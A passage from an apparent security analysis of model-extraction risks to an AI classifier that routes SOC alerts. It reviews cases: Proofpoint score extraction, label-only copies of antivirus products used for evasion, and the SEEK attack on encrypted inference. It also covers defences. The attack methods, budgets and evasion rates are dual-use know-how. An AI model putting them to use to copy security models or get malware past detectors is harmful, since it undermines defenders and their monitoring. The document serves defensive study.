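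*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu 许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's methods for preventing distillation. Some restrict access to the model's reasoning or block attempts to extract it. Others depend on a customer's history. Anthropic sets tighter limits for accounts that keep trying, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. The filter that blocks requests has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but legitimate customers still have to pay for the requests it blocks.

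These results are weak evidence about a label-only classifier, which returns no reasoning that could be hidden. The limits and bans would be easier to apply to one. But if a filter wrongly blocked one request in a thousand, a SOC with a million alerts a quarter would be left waiting for 1,000 verdicts.

### A stateless classifier behind a stateful gateway

A provider doesn't have to choose between a classifier without a record and a service with one. It can put a gateway, a server that controls access, in front of the classifier:

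1. The SOC removes the fields that the classifier doesn't need, and sends the alert with its account key.
2. The gateway checks the key and the account's record, and decides whether to accept the query.
3. It forwards the alert to the classifier without the account's name.
4. The classifier returns a label and deletes the alert.
5. The gateway updates the account's record and passes the label to the SOC.

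The classifier still computes *y* = *C*(*x*), so one alert can't influence the verdict on another. Only the gateway's decision to accept or refuse a query depends on history. If the gateway detects signs of extraction, it can notify someone at the provider, who can call the SOC before cutting off the SOC's access. HODA would fit this design well. The classifier would send each query's hardness to the gateway along with the label, and the gateway would add the hardness to the account's counts without passing it on.

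For AIDR, the arrangement could be simpler. If a SOC has trained its own router and hosts it in the cloud, nobody else needs to query it. The cloud can refuse every request that doesn't come from the SOC's gateway, which removes the problem of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The gateway mainly has to detect when someone with stolen credentials sends far more queries than usual. It can run on the SOC's premises, which keeps the record there too. A vendor that sells one classifier to many SOCs has to run the gateway itself, since some of those customers may be attackers.

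The price is that the record can reveal something about the SOC, and more detailed records reveal more:

| What the gateway keeps for each account | What it can do with it | What a thief could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A count of queries | Enforce a limit | How busy the SOC is, and perhaps when it is under attack |
| HODA's 5 or 11 counts | Detect unusual inputs | How unusual the SOC's alerts are |
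| The range of values tried in each leaf | Estimate how much of a decision tree the customer has explored | The extreme values in the SOC's alerts |
| Embeddings of recent queries | Compare windows of traffic | Roughly what the alerts were about |
| All queries and answers | Run any detector, including on old traffic | The alerts themselves, and a training set for a surrogate |

A count and HODA's numbers reveal much less than the alerts do, so it is sensible to start with them. Finding groups of attackers requires more data than these, because the gateway has to compare accounts. The gateway should not reject a query merely because another customer sent a similar one, since the rejection would leak information about that customer.

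The provider also has to decide how long to keep the record. If it deletes everything after 30 days, an attacker can spread 102,400 queries over a year and send about 280 a day, a small fraction of what an ordinary SOC sends. Keeping detailed records for the whole year would give the provider a better chance of noticing the attack, but someone could then steal a year's records of the SOC's activity.

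## Copies made of deployed security products

In most of the experiments so far, researchers copied image classifiers or small models that they had trained themselves. They have also copied an email filter and several antivirus programs that people were using at the time. The email filter exposed its scores, while the antivirus programs returned only labels.

### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

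Proofpoint sells a filter that checks a company's incoming email. In 2019, the filter wrote several scores into each email's headers, the lines of technical information that email programs usually hide. In a talk at the security conference DerbyCon, Pearce and Landers showed how to train a copy of the filter on such scores. They released the code and scored emails from the talk as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

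*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the US research organisation MITRE, includes the attack, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reprints the step-by-step account. The researchers chose to copy a score called "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the filter's scores for spam and phishing. It usually fell between 1 and 999, with higher numbers for safer emails, so it could carry about ten times as much information per email as a label of "spam" or "not spam". They then trained a neural network to predict the score from the words in an email, regardless of their order.

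The copy showed that words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well with the filter, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. The researchers used this to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. According to MITRE, these emails went undetected. The official vulnerability entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), covers versions up to 8 September 2019. It mentions only better scores and describes delivery as the attacker's goal.

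### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) confirmed that the problem affected every version of the filter but rated its severity at 3.7 out of 10. The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leaked scores but not any malicious emails that a copy might help to deliver.

Proofpoint said that the copied number is an interim score the filter doesn't use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine, MLX, detects only spam, not malware. This makes the copy less useful than MITRE's account suggests. But an interim score can still help an attacker if it influences the final one, and the researchers chose theirs because it correlated with the filter's other scores. MITRE's summary doesn't give the number of emails that got through, so it is hard to tell how much the copy helped.

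The scores could reach outsiders through bounce messages. If someone writes to an address that doesn't exist, the company's mail server may return the email with an error message. By then the filter has added its header, so the sender receives the scores too. Proofpoint recommends a setting that stops such emails before they reach the mail server. Customers can also remove the score header, which Proofpoint says has no impact on the filter's effectiveness. Hiding scores is therefore less of a drawback here than it would be for the SOC that Khanna and colleagues worked with, which needed the scores to decide which alerts to close.

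Removing the header gives a customer only limited protection, though. If other customers use the same MLX engine, an attacker can collect scores from a company whose server still returns them in bounce messages. The attacker can also become a customer and read the scores on their own mail.

Proofpoint also argued that the attack assumes fixed rules, whereas the company updates its spam rules every five minutes. An attacker who collected scores for a month would train the copy on scores from more than 8,000 versions of the rules. But the updates make the copy less accurate only if they change the scores of emails like the attacker's. A new rule against fake delivery notices, for example, may not change the score of an email about asset calculations.

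Proofpoint's strongest argument concerns a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which the vast majority of its customers use alongside MLX. This engine updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and Proofpoint concluded that nobody could copy it from a batch of collected scores. Unlike the detectors in the previous section, it doesn't have to notice an attack to resist one. The score depends on both the email *x* and *S*ᵣ, the information that the service holds about recipient *r*:

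*y* = *C*(*x*, *S*ᵣ)

An attacker who collects scores from their own mailboxes learns how the filter treats those mailboxes, and it may treat the accountant's differently.

How well this works depends on how much the scores differ between recipients. If the personal information changes the verdict on 5% of emails, a perfect copy of the shared part would still give the right verdict on the other 95%. Someone could measure this by training a copy on scores from some recipients and testing it on emails to others, but Proofpoint's reply includes no such test. The model card that Proofpoint (2026) published for its detection systems describes how the company compares each new model with the old one on labelled data and live traffic, but reports nothing about extraction.

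Proofpoint expects the information its engine stores to protect its model, whereas Zhao and colleagues expect statelessness to protect AIDR. Even without a test, Proofpoint's reasoning is more plausible.

### Malware detectors that return only a label

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) copied malware detectors using only their labels. Three of the targets were classifiers that anyone can download, one trained on 600,000 files and the others on about 20 million. The other four were unnamed commercial antivirus products for Windows.

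The researchers compared the copies at fixed false-positive rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that a detector wrongly flags as malicious. It has to be very low, because even a 1% rate would produce 2,000 false alarms on a computer with 200,000 harmless files. Each copy gave files a score, and the researchers set its threshold for "malicious" high enough to keep false positives at the chosen rate. A poor copy misses a lot of malware at that threshold, so it agrees with the target less often.

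The researchers had a budget of 25,000 queries for the downloadable classifiers. They ran the loop of querying and retraining for ten rounds, with 1,750 new files in each. The best copies agreed with their targets on 97.8% of files at a false-positive rate of 1%, 98.9% at 0.6%, and 99.1% at 0.2%. About 13,000 queries were enough to reach this level of agreement.

Those copies took an unusual extra input: whether the file really was malicious. This makes them useless as malware detectors, but a malware author can supply that input for their own files. Agreement also depended on how closely the attacker's files matched the target's training data. When the researchers attacked the two larger classifiers with files from a different collection, the best agreement fell to about 96%, even though they allowed false-positive rates of 8% and 11%.

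For the antivirus products, the budget was 4,000 queries. Each product ran on a virtual machine without an internet connection and scanned files without running them. The table gives the percentage of files on which each copy agreed with the product, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last row, for comparison, is an imaginary detector that never makes a mistake:

| Copy | AV1 | AV2 | AV3 | AV4 |
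|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network, 4,000 queries | 78.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| With extra labelled data, 4,000 queries | 97.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| With extra labelled data, about 140,000 queries | 96.7 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Detector that is always right | 98.2 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 96.9 |

The extra data came from a public collection of file measurements with correct labels, and the researchers never sent it to the antivirus products. Adding it raised the copies' agreement with the products by 16 to 19 points, while sending 35 times as many queries made almost no difference. A query limit would have done little against this attack unless it was well below 4,000 queries.

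A detector that is always right agrees with a product whenever the product is right. As the last row shows, such a detector would match the first three products better than the copies made with 4,000 queries did, and the fourth about as well, without sending any queries. High agreement with an accurate product is therefore weak evidence that a copy has learned the product's mistakes, which an intruder needs.

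The published figures make it possible to check. Let *a* be the agreement, *c* the copy's accuracy and *e* the product's error rate. With only two labels, the share of files that both get wrong is

(*a* − *c* + *e*)/2

This works because *a* − *c* is the share of files that both get wrong minus the share that only the product gets wrong, while *e* is the sum of the same two shares. For AV1, *a* is 97.37%, *c* is 99.11% and *e* is 1.80%, so both were wrong on about 0.03% of files. The copy shared only about 2% of AV1's mistakes. It was a good malware detector, and it agreed with AV1 almost entirely because both were usually right.

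The copies still helped with evasion. In one test, AV1 detected 89% of the original malware but only about 56% of the versions the researchers had altered using copies. AV2 still detected more than 96% of the altered versions. However, the three downloadable classifiers were about as useful for evading the antivirus products as the copies, so querying the products had gained the attacker little. Rigaki and Garcia argue that copies are the better choice over time, because a fixed public model can't adapt to new malware.

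The researchers then connected the products to the internet, which gave them updates and access to cloud detection. In the same test, AV3 caught about 83% of the altered files, up from about 48% offline. The copies imitated only the offline products, so this part of the study provides little evidence about how easily someone could copy the cloud systems.

### Eleven antivirus products and the bytes they look for

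In a larger study four years later, *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied eleven antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and the open-source ClamAV. Each returned only "malicious" or "benign". The researchers used 241,070 files, about half of them malicious. For each malicious file, they found which bytes a product's verdict depended on, using an average of 66.53 queries per file. They then trained a copy of each product to predict both the verdict and the location of these bytes.

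On average, the copies gave the same verdict as the products on 97.43% of the test files. Two of Rigaki and Garcia's designs, trained on the same files but only on verdicts, reached about 94.5%. The copies also located 85% of the decisive bytes. Yang and colleagues could check the bytes they had found for ClamAV, because its detection rules are public. They traced the rules to exact places in 96.6% of the malicious files, and in 97.4% of those files the places overlapped with these bytes.

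These copies did learn the products' mistakes. On average, the products classified 91.46% of the test files correctly, and the copies 91.04%. By the same formula, a product and its copy both misclassified 7.47% of the files, out of the 8.54% that the product misclassified, so the copies reproduced about 87% of the mistakes. The clearest example is a product listed as FProtect, which classified only 66% of the files correctly. Its copy agreed with it on 98% of the files, whereas a detector that was always right would have agreed on 66%. The products in this study made more mistakes than AV1, which probably gave the copies more mistakes to learn from.

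When the researchers used their knowledge of the decisive bytes to alter malware, an average of 84% of the files got past the products' scans. Two general evasion methods that relied only on the copies' verdicts succeeded 9% and 21% of the time. A copy can therefore match almost every verdict and still be a poor guide to evasion if the attacker doesn't know what the verdicts depend on. The researchers could also make harmless programs set off false alarms in nine of the eleven products. An attacker could use this to waste the time of analysts in a SOC.

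Each product's training set contained 100,478 malicious files, so finding the bytes took about 6.7 million queries per product. This was feasible because the researchers ran the products without query limits and each file took only 1.91 seconds, or just over two days for the whole set. The same number of queries would take about five months on a hosted classifier that took two seconds per answer.

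The copies still matched the products closely when the researchers retested seven of them after three and seven months, leaving out four that were offline tools or had been discontinued. Average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% and then to 95.94%. Windows Defender changed the most, by 2.29 percentage points, and ESET the least, by 0.21. This weakens Proofpoint's argument that frequent updates protect a filter, since a product can receive many updates without changing its verdicts on most existing files. But the researchers used the same test files each time, so the result doesn't show how well an old copy would predict verdicts on new malware. Spam may also change faster than the patterns antivirus products look for.

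The study is also limited to static detection, in which the product examines a file without running it, and to files no larger than 1 MB. A product that also watches what the program does, or checks the file in the cloud, might still catch malware that static detection misses. The method works best when a verdict depends on very few bytes, and the researchers stopped looking after finding 20 decisive places in a file. About 93% of the malicious files had fewer than 20. However, a language model that reads a whole alert may base its verdict on many weak clues, leaving no small set of decisive bytes to find.

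### What the cases can show about a SOC's router

The products differ from AIDR's router most of all in who could query them:

| Case | What the product returned | Whether it kept state | Who could query it | What the researchers copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's MLX engine | Several scores in email headers | Rules changed every five minutes; no record of queries mentioned | Customers, and outsiders who received bounces | An interim spam score |
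| Three public classifiers (Rigaki and Garcia) | Scores, of which the researchers used only the resulting labels | No | Anyone who downloaded them | Verdicts |
| Four antivirus products (Rigaki and Garcia) | Labels | No updates during copying; no record of queries mentioned | Anyone who installed them | Offline verdicts |
| Eleven antivirus products (Yang and colleagues) | Labels | Seven tested again after updates; no query limits | Anyone who installed them | Verdicts and the bytes behind them |
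| AIDR's router | A category and a confidence score | No | The SOC, the cloud provider and anyone with stolen credentials | Nothing so far |

In every successful case, the attacker could submit inputs and read the answers. Outsiders usually can't see the labels from a SOC's private router, so these cases don't show that outsiders can copy one. But the cases suggest that returning only a label wouldn't stop someone with stolen credentials. AIDR's router takes 0.22 seconds per alert, so a thief could send 4,000 queries in about 15 minutes. The SOC in Khanna and colleagues' study handles almost three times that many events on an ordinary day.

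However, the thief would probably get a worse copy than Rigaki and Garcia did. Their best antivirus copies depended on a large public collection of labelled files, whereas SOCs have good reasons not to publish their alerts, which contain user names and commands. Without the public collection, the plain network agreed with the antivirus products on only about 80% of files. The router also chooses between six categories instead of two, so its copy would have more boundaries to learn.

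Knowing which features a classifier uses can make up for some of these disadvantages. MITRE lists an exercise in which Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's malware models. The exercise tested a common cloud arrangement, in which customers' computers calculate a file's features and send them to the security company's servers. The researchers had no access to the model's internals, but knowing the features was enough to get most of their altered malware past it. Zhao and colleagues publish several of the fields in AIDR's alerts, so an attacker already knows part of what the router receives.

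If a vendor sold the same router to many SOCs, the antivirus cases would be a closer match, because an attacker could subscribe. Unlike an antivirus company, though, the vendor could count every query, because queries to a hosted router pass through the vendor's servers. Antivirus software runs on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can scan millions of files without anyone counting. A query limit that left room for ordinary customers could block the 6.7 million queries that Yang and colleagues needed, but not 4,000 queries.

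Proofpoint's email filter disclosed its scores in ordinary bounce messages, so outsiders could get them without breaking in. Even a SOC with a private router could make a similar mistake by automatically telling employees how its classifier judged the emails they reported. An attacker who controlled one employee's mailbox could then report their own emails and collect the labels.

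## Exposure that remains when the cloud returns only a label

Suppose a SOC adopts AIDR with a better router. The cloud returns one of six categories or "unsure", with no score, and the provider deletes each alert after answering. The experts on the SOC's premises then grade the alert. All four attackers can still learn something under this design, and the most valuable things to steal are on the SOC's own machines.

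### What an outsider can infer

The outsider who mailed the accountant a malicious spreadsheet may see what happens next, even though they never see the router's category. If the macro contacts their server, the email got through and the macro ran. If they take over an employee's account and lose access an hour later, somebody or something probably noticed. Each outcome gives them a rough label for the whole defence, including the router, the expert, the analyst and any other security tools.

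Such labels are slow to collect. Suppose a reaction is misleading 30% of the time, perhaps because the analysts were busy. Each reaction carries at most 1 − *H*(0.3) = 0.12 bits, where *H* is the entropy, compared with 1 bit for a reliable yes-or-no label. Copying a linear classifier with 20 features takes about 400 bits, so the outsider would need at least 3,400 reactions. At one a day, that would take more than nine years, and each attempt could expose the outsider.

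Most outsiders don't need a copy of the classifier, because a single successful attack is enough. Zhao and colleagues report that AIDR identifies 93.5% of high-risk and critical alerts. If every attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of being missed, an outsider would need about 15 attempts on average to succeed, and would raise about 14 correctly graded alerts along the way. Real attempts aren't independent, since small variations of one attack tend to succeed or fail together.

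A SOC can make its reactions less informative, for example by having its mail server send the same response whether it delivers a message or quarantines it. But the SOC shouldn't delay blocking a stolen account just to hide its verdict, because the intruder could keep using the account in the meantime. It also can't hide a successful attack from the attacker.

### Customers and stolen keys

Someone who can query the router gets a reliable label every time. RAND rates extraction as low to moderate in difficulty when a service has no safeguards such as access controls or query limits. An intruder could use a copy of the router to find a version of their malware that the router sends to the wrong expert.

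AIDR's test results allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. If random routing chooses evenly among four experts, three alerts in four go to the wrong one. AIDR graded 87.2% of alerts correctly with random routing and 94.2% with its normal routing. If normal routing almost always picks the right expert, the accuracy *w* on misrouted alerts follows from:

0.25 × 94.2 + 0.75 × *w* = 87.2

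This gives *w* = 84.9%, so misrouting an alert would raise the chance of a wrong grade from about 6% to about 15%. Some of those wrong grades would overstate the risk, which wouldn't help the intruder.

If the router serves a single SOC, the best control is a private gateway. *Input threats*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends that AI agents use short-lived credentials tied to a verified identity and environment. Such credentials would also suit a gateway, because a stolen one would soon expire and wouldn't work on another machine. A vendor with many customers has to rely more on identity checks and monitoring.

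Short-lived credentials don't stop an intruder who controls the gateway, so the SOC also needs a query limit. OWASP points out that limits slow attacks rather than prevent them. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute. It also warns that limits may be unsuitable for security monitoring that must analyse all traffic.

AIDR could avoid this problem by using keyword rules on the SOC's premises to choose an expert for any alerts above the limit. Keyword rules were 2.8 points less accurate than normal routing, so every thousand alerts above the limit would produce about 28 more wrong grades. AIDR can therefore work under a much stricter limit than a SOC that depends on the cloud for its final verdicts.

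### What the provider sees

The provider has to hold each alert in memory while classifying it, however quickly it then deletes the alert. A contract can forbid the provider from keeping alerts but can't physically prevent it, so the safest approach is to send less information.

Removing fields from the cloud's copy of an alert should do fairly little harm in AIDR, because the experts still receive the complete alert and only the choice of expert is affected. The SOC could remove user names, addresses and file hashes one at a time, and measure how much of the router's 2.8-point advantage over keyword rules remains. If the advantage disappears, the SOC might as well use the keyword rules and send the provider nothing.

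Some details are useful only because they show which events belong together. Sahay and colleagues include fields for IP addresses in their prompts, but write that they anonymised the data before the language model processed it. In one of their tests, a computer contacted another on many different ports within a short time, which suggested that an attacker was scanning for a way in. This pattern remains visible if the SOC always replaces an address with the same made-up name, such as "host A", but not if it invents a new name each time.

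The SOC needs a secret key to generate these names safely. An ordinary hash of an IP address isn't enough, because IPv4, the older and still common format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the provider could hash them all and look for matches. File hashes need different treatment, since their main use is to recognise known files. The SOC can look them up itself and tell the router only whether a file is known malware, known to be harmless, or unknown.

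A SOC can also send fewer alerts. Sahay and colleagues used smaller models to choose which traffic to send to the language model, which reduced the amount sent by 63–65% in a simulated network. Two of the four settings they tested still forwarded nearly all the true alerts, while another achieved a similar reduction but missed more of them.

Confidential computing further protects whatever the SOC sends. The provider runs the classifier in memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server and from the provider's own administrators. The chip can also sign a statement of which software is running, which the SOC can check before sending an alert. A flaw in the chip could still expose the data. Like the other measures against the provider, confidential computing protects the alerts but doesn't make the router harder to copy.

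### Why encrypted inference doesn't stop extraction

Encrypted inference goes further by letting the provider classify an alert without ever seeing it. One approach uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The faster forms allow only a limited number of multiplications and can't compute ReLU directly, so many systems combine them with a protocol that the client and server run together:

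1. The client encrypts the input and sends it to the server.
2. The server applies the first layer's weights and biases to the encrypted input.
3. The server subtracts a random number from each result and returns it. The client can decrypt this, but the random number hides the real value.
4. The client and server jointly compute the ReLU, and the client receives another hidden value. It encrypts this and sends it back for the next layer.
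5. After the last layer, the client learns only the label.

This protects the model if the client follows the rules. But *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) showed that a dishonest client can add any number to the hidden values in steps 3 and 4 without the server detecting it. The client can use this to measure the values inside the network, even though it sees only labels.

The attacker first finds a point where the scores for two labels are tied. Suppose one unit's value there is −0.8, so its ReLU outputs 0. If the attacker adds 0.5, the output is still 0 and the tie holds. If they add 1, the output becomes 0.2 and the tie almost certainly breaks. They can check whether the tie holds by nudging the final scores slightly towards one label and then the other. If it does, the label follows each nudge. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between 0.5 and 1 and finds that the tie breaks once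 they add more than 0.8, so the original value was −0.8.

They can then work out the weights. Changing the hidden values in the previous layer lets them set all of the unit's inputs to zero, so that its value equals its bias. If that value is −0.8, and setting one input to 1 changes it to −0.3, the weight on that input is −0.3 − (−0.8) = 0.5.

Chen and Fan tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The attack needed 45.8 calls per parameter on average and recovered the weights with an average relative error of about 0.004%. Unlike attacks that use ordinary queries, it can also recover the weights' original scale, because the attacker measures the values inside the network. Only the last layer remains partly undetermined.

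Recovering the whole network would take about 536 million calls. At the 0.22 seconds AIDR's router needs per alert, the calls would take nearly four years, although several clients could share the work because the attack can recover each layer separately. A query limit would therefore still be useful. Chen and Fan attacked an image classifier, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work on a language model like AIDR's router.

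Providers can prevent this attack with a protocol that detects when the client changes a hidden value. They can also use slower forms of encryption that let the server run the whole network without involving the client between layers. With either defence, the client still gets the label, so all ordinary label-only attacks remain possible. Encryption may make these attacks harder to detect, because the provider can count the queries but can't check whether their contents look suspicious.

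### The experts' answers and weights

These protections for the router do not cover the experts. AIDR sends each expert's reasoning, verdict and confidence score to a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system, which takes actions such as opening a ticket or blocking an account. AIDR also logs every decision for auditors. An intruder who can read the SOAR system or the logs may get the scores and explanations that the cloud router withholds.

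AIDR's logs would make a good training set for a surrogate if they contain the alerts and the experts' full answers. Zhao and colleagues trained the experts on nearly the same data, except that each alert was paired with the correct answer instead of the expert's. The training sets for all four experts contained about 70,700 alerts. The SOC that Khanna and colleagues studied processes about 11,000 events a day, so the logs there would reach that size in less than a week.

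The SOC can limit this risk by giving each system and person only what they need. The SOAR system may need only the risk level and threat type to choose a response. Analysts need the reasoning for the alerts they are investigating, but few need to export a week of it. An unusually large export should trigger an alert.

An intruder who breaks into the server that runs the experts can take the models themselves. The underlying language models, Qwen3-14B and LLaMA3-8B, are public, so the intruder can download them legally and needs to steal only the extra weights. If those weights make up 2–3% of the larger model's size and use 16 bits each, they would take up less than a gigabyte.

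Stolen weights are more useful to an attacker than a typical surrogate. OWASP estimates that evasion takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many when they know everything. According to OWASP, attacks other than evasion usually need a more detailed copy than extraction can produce. An attacker with the weights has the model itself, so they could also try to find out which alerts the SOC used for training.

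The SOC may have left copies of the experts elsewhere. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's X-Force Red, describes attacks on platforms where companies train, store and deploy models. It shows that someone with stolen credentials could take models from Microsoft's and Google's platforms and from BigML. Tramèr and colleagues needed more than a thousand queries to copy a decision tree on BigML, but an intruder with the right permissions can download the original.

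If a SOC trains its experts on such a platform, running the experts on its own premises doesn't protect the copies on the platform. Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these services, and recommend that companies simulate attacks on their platforms and build detection for those attacks. They also pass on more basic advice, such as keeping a list of all models and datasets and restricting access to them.

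MITRE's advice, as reprinted by PromptRiskDB, includes avoiding "edge" devices, meaning devices outside the central servers, to limit what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs. AIDR's design seems to conflict with this because it keeps the experts on the SOC's server. The advice makes sense for software on customers' laptops, which an attacker can buy and study, but an attacker has to break into a SOC's server first. Keeping the experts there hides their verdicts from the cloud provider but makes the SOC responsible for guarding the weights. That seems a good trade for a SOC that already has to protect its alerts.

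OWASP's guide, in a copy hosted by the certification company EXIN, lists controls against direct theft that include keeping the running model confidential and obfuscating it. Encrypting the weight file helps if someone steals the disk, but the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with full control of an ordinary server can still read them. The SOC could also add a watermark, a hidden feature that lets it recognise its model later. A watermark might help prove theft by a competitor who sells a copy, but it doesn't help against an intruder who uses the copy in private.

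### Substitutes that need no queries

An attacker can also build a substitute without taking anything from the SOC. MITRE notes that organisations often train publicly available model designs on their own data, so knowing the design helps an attacker build a more realistic substitute. Zhao and colleagues publish the router's prompt, the experts' base models, the main training settings and a link to the competition page where they got their alerts.

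Withholding a model doesn't necessarily stop others from rebuilding it. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. MITRE records that researchers at Brown University replicated the model from OpenAI's published information and open-source materials before the full release.

A real SOC would train its experts on its own alerts, which an outsider doesn't have. One of AIDR's tests suggests how much this matters. The system graded 93.8% of alerts correctly when they came from the same collection as its training data, but only 72.1% of records from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic. Further training on 500 UNSW-NB15 records raised the second figure to 81.7%.

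A substitute trained on public data might similarly start out mediocre and improve quickly with a few hundred of the SOC's verdicts. A log that grows by 11,000 events a day gains 500 in about an hour. But the test measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so it is only a rough guide to how well a substitute would reproduce the experts' mistakes.

A poor copy can still help an intruder choose which attack to try. Suppose the intruder has 1,000 variations of a malicious script and the experts would miss 65 of them. The intruder's copy gives the same answer as the experts 80% of the time, both for the scripts they miss and for those they catch:

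| | Experts miss it | Experts catch it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scripts | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |
| Scripts that the copy labels harmless | 52 | 187 | 239 |

If the intruder picks a script at random from the 239 that the copy labels harmless, the chance that the experts miss it is 52/239, or 22%, compared with 6.5% without the copy. The average number of attempts needed falls from about 15 to about 5, assuming the attempts are independent.

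A copy with much higher overall fidelity could also be useless for finding scripts to try. One that labels every script malicious would match the experts' labels on 93.5% of the 1,000 scripts but would not identify any candidates. The copies of antivirus products had a similar weakness when the attacker didn't know which bytes mattered.

Publishing less about a model makes it harder to build an accurate substitute, according to the MITRE advice on PromptRiskDB. If Zhao and colleagues had published less, other researchers would have found it harder to check their results. A SOC that uses AIDR can keep its own prompt, base models and training data private without that drawback. Keeping them private won't stop an attacker from trying several likely public models, so the SOC also needs to test its experts against disguised attacks and use other kinds of detection as well.

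### Remaining risks and controls

MITRE treats limited output as one of several defences against model extraction. Its suggestions, as reprinted on PromptRiskDB, include showing fewer results, using less specific categories and making numbers less precise. They also include logging and limits on the number of queries, which PromptRiskDB also lists as a defence against substitute models.

OWASP recommends obscuring confidence scores as a defence against input attacks in general, but doesn't include this among its defences specific to model extraction. Those are mainly access control, rate limits and monitoring. Monitoring requires a record of how people use the model, so OWASP's advice conflicts with the idea that keeping no record prevents extraction.

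| Attacker | What they can still get | Most useful controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Slow, unreliable hints from visible reactions | Giving the same response whether or not the SOC blocks something | Only the estimate of 3,400 reactions for a small linear classifier |
| Customer, or thief with a key | A label for every query | Short-lived credentials, a private gateway and query limits | Rigaki and Garcia copied antivirus products with 4,000 labels each, plus public data; OWASP says limits only slow attacks |
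| Cloud provider | The content of every alert it receives | Removing or disguising fields, sending fewer alerts, and confidential computing | Sahay and colleagues used anonymised data; AIDR loses only 2.8 points with keyword rules |
| Dishonest client of an encrypted classifier | Nearly exact weights, or at least labels | A protocol that checks the client, and query limits | Chen and Fan recovered the weights of an image classifier |
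| Someone who can read the SOC's logs | The experts' verdicts, and perhaps their reasoning and scores | Narrow permissions and alerts for large exports | OWASP lists stolen logs as a source of training data for copies |
| Intruder on the experts' server or training platform | The original weights | Restricted access, encrypted storage and monitoring of downloads | Hawkins and Thompson demonstrated theft from three platforms |
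| Anyone with public data and models | A rough substitute | Publishing less, testing against disguised attacks, and using other detectors | MITRE records the replication of GPT-2 and Kaspersky's evasion test |
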